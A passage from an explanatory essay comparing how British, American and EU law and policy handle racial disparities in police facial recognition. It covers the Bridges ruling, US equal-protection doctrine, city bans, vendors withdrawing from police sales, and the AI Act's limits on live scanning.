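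The third ruling rests on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to give proper consideration to the effects of their policies on different groups. South Wales Police relied partly on an officer's review of past alerts, which had found no sign of bias. But the force did not know the racial mix of everyone the cameras had scanned, so the review could not show whether the error rates were equal. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the court accepted might be understandable but said did not excuse the police from their duty. The court also found that having a person check each alert was not enough to meet the duty.

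The court did not find that the software was biased. It also rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him had been disproportionate, so police could resume using live facial recognition once they had corrected the faults. The force said it could work with the ruling, while Liberty, the group that represented Bridges, continued to call for a ban.

The later National Physical Laboratory tests and the pause in Essex are some evidence that the duty works. But the duty concerns how a force makes decisions, and does not guarantee equal results. Bridges requires a force to look for a racial gap but sets no limit on how large a gap it may accept. In 2024 police chiefs went back to a threshold that they knew produced biased results.

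In 2022 Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use of facial recognition with a law that requires software to find at least 98 percent of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. The 98 percent requirement limits missed matches, but wrongful arrests come from false matches. The old British police software would have met it at a threshold of 0.80, even though about one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned a false match at that setting. The requirement for minimal variation could exclude such software, but only if officials apply it to false matches and decide how much variation is minimal.

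Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, have challenged the Metropolitan Police (the Met) over the other issue in Bridges, officers' discretion over where to use live facial recognition. They argue that the Met's policy still lets officers use it almost anywhere in London, so people can't predict when police will scan them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, intervened in the case and said in 2025 that the policy was incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. The Met says its use of the technology is lawful and proportionate, and cites the wanted people it has caught.

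The High Court heard the case in January 2026. The Met has continued to expand its use of the cameras despite the challenge. Even a complete victory for Thompson and Carlo would mainly affect where and why police scan faces, and would not necessarily make the software less likely to mistake Thompson for someone else.

The government has proposed replacing this patchwork with a dedicated law. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on when police should be allowed to use facial recognition and similar technologies, who should authorise their use, and whether one body should oversee it. Ministers want police to use the technology more widely, and say clearer rules would give forces the confidence to do so. Civil liberties groups want Parliament to severely limit or ban live scanning. A statute could settle questions that Bridges left open, such as how large a racial gap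 police may accept.

### Why American equality law reaches so few errors

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of "the equal protection of the laws" usually does not forbid police from using software that wrongly matches Black people more often. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a written test for applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, was not unconstitutional just because Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. Someone who challenges a rule that treats everyone alike on its face must generally prove that officials acted with a discriminatory purpose.

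In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It said that officials who know a policy will hurt one group more than another are intentionally discriminating only if they chose it at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it.

That distinction excludes most cases of unequal error. Suppose an American police force learned that its threshold produced ten times as many false matches for Black women as for white women, and kept it to get more leads. It would have kept the threshold in spite of its effect on Black women, so an equal-protection claim would probably fail. British law would at least require a force to investigate and consider the disparity. The constitutional guarantee also binds governments, so it generally does not apply to a private company that sells a biased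 product.

Strong evidence of intent, such as messages showing that officers ran searches only when a suspect was Black, could still win a case. Courts would also apply much stricter scrutiny to a rule that openly treated people differently by race. If police set a separate threshold for each race to equalise false matches, they would be classifying people by race, and a court might strike down that technical repair more readily than it would rule against the unequal results the repair was meant to correct.

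Civil rights statutes offer little protection against unintentional discrimination. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including most police forces. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. The Justice Department could enforce its own regulations against unjustified unequal effects until it repealed them in December 2025. Some states, including Illinois, still allow lawsuits over unequal effects.

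Supporters of the purpose requirement worry that, without it, courts would have to review almost every tax, test and policing policy, since few affect all races equally. That is a reasonable concern about constitutional law in general, but the requirement leaves people harmed by biased software without a remedy unless they can show some other wrong.

This is why the wrongful-arrest suits rely heavily on the Fourth Amendment. Osorio does not have to prove anything about race, and a white plaintiff can make the same claim. But the claim helps only after police have searched or seized someone without good enough grounds. It does not help a Black resident who repeatedly appears on candidate lists without being arrested, and a court can decide it without considering whether the software's error rates differ by race.

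### Bans by cities

Some cities have banned police from using facial recognition, which avoids the need to decide which errors are acceptable. San Francisco was the first American city to do so, in May 2019, and its ban also covered other city departments. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed, and Portland, Oregon, also restricted the technology's use by private businesses. Supporters such as the ACLU argued that better accuracy would not remove the threat of mass surveillance. Police objected that they would lose leads in serious cases.

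New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020. In 2022 it again allowed police to search for suspects in violent crimes, but still prohibited using the technology for general surveillance. In 2025, The Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been scanning faces in the street and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent suspended the alerts that spring.

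City bans also don't bind neighbouring forces. The Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked outside agencies to run searches for them. The known requests were few, so the bans may still have prevented many searches. No good study shows how many, or whether the bans reduced wrongful arrests. A ban is more likely to work if it also covers requests to other agencies, results they volunteer, and alerts from private cameras.

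Detroit bans live and mobile facial recognition but allows police to search still images when investigating serious crimes. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes requiring warrants for facial recognition searches. Warrants could stop police from using the software for trivial offences or to identify protesters, but they would not make the results more accurate.

### Companies that stopped selling

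In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

In 2021 Amazon indefinitely extended its suspension, which applies to police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with exceptions such as finding missing children. In 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Amazon's Rekognition, although Amazon said its policy had not changed. Microsoft tightened its terms the same year to stop American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build the British Home Office a biometrics system that includes face matching, and said this did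 not conflict with its promise.

These withdrawals mattered more as a signal than as a limit on police, who could still buy from Clearview, NEC, Idemia and other specialists. They may even have removed from the market some companies that were especially sensitive to public criticism. Companies can also change their policies whenever they like, unlike police forces bound by law.

### The European Union's limits on live scanning

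Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for particular missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a country must first pass its own law allowing it. Police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start scanning and apply within 24 hours.

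Amnesty International and other rights groups wanted a complete ban and warned that the exceptions would make live surveillance seem legitimate. Governments that sought the exceptions argued that police need the technology to counter terrorism and find missing children. The Act is stricter than the rules in Britain, where the Met has scanned millions of faces without asking a judge to approve each deployment.

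The known American wrongful arrests came mostly from searches of stored images, which the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk but does not ban. The Act forbids basing a legally harmful decision about someone solely on the output of such a search. It also generally requires two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although governments may exempt police. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

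Detroit has two examiners and a supervisor approve each facial recognition lead. Reviewers who compare the same two faces can be misled by the same resemblance, but the city also requires evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face.
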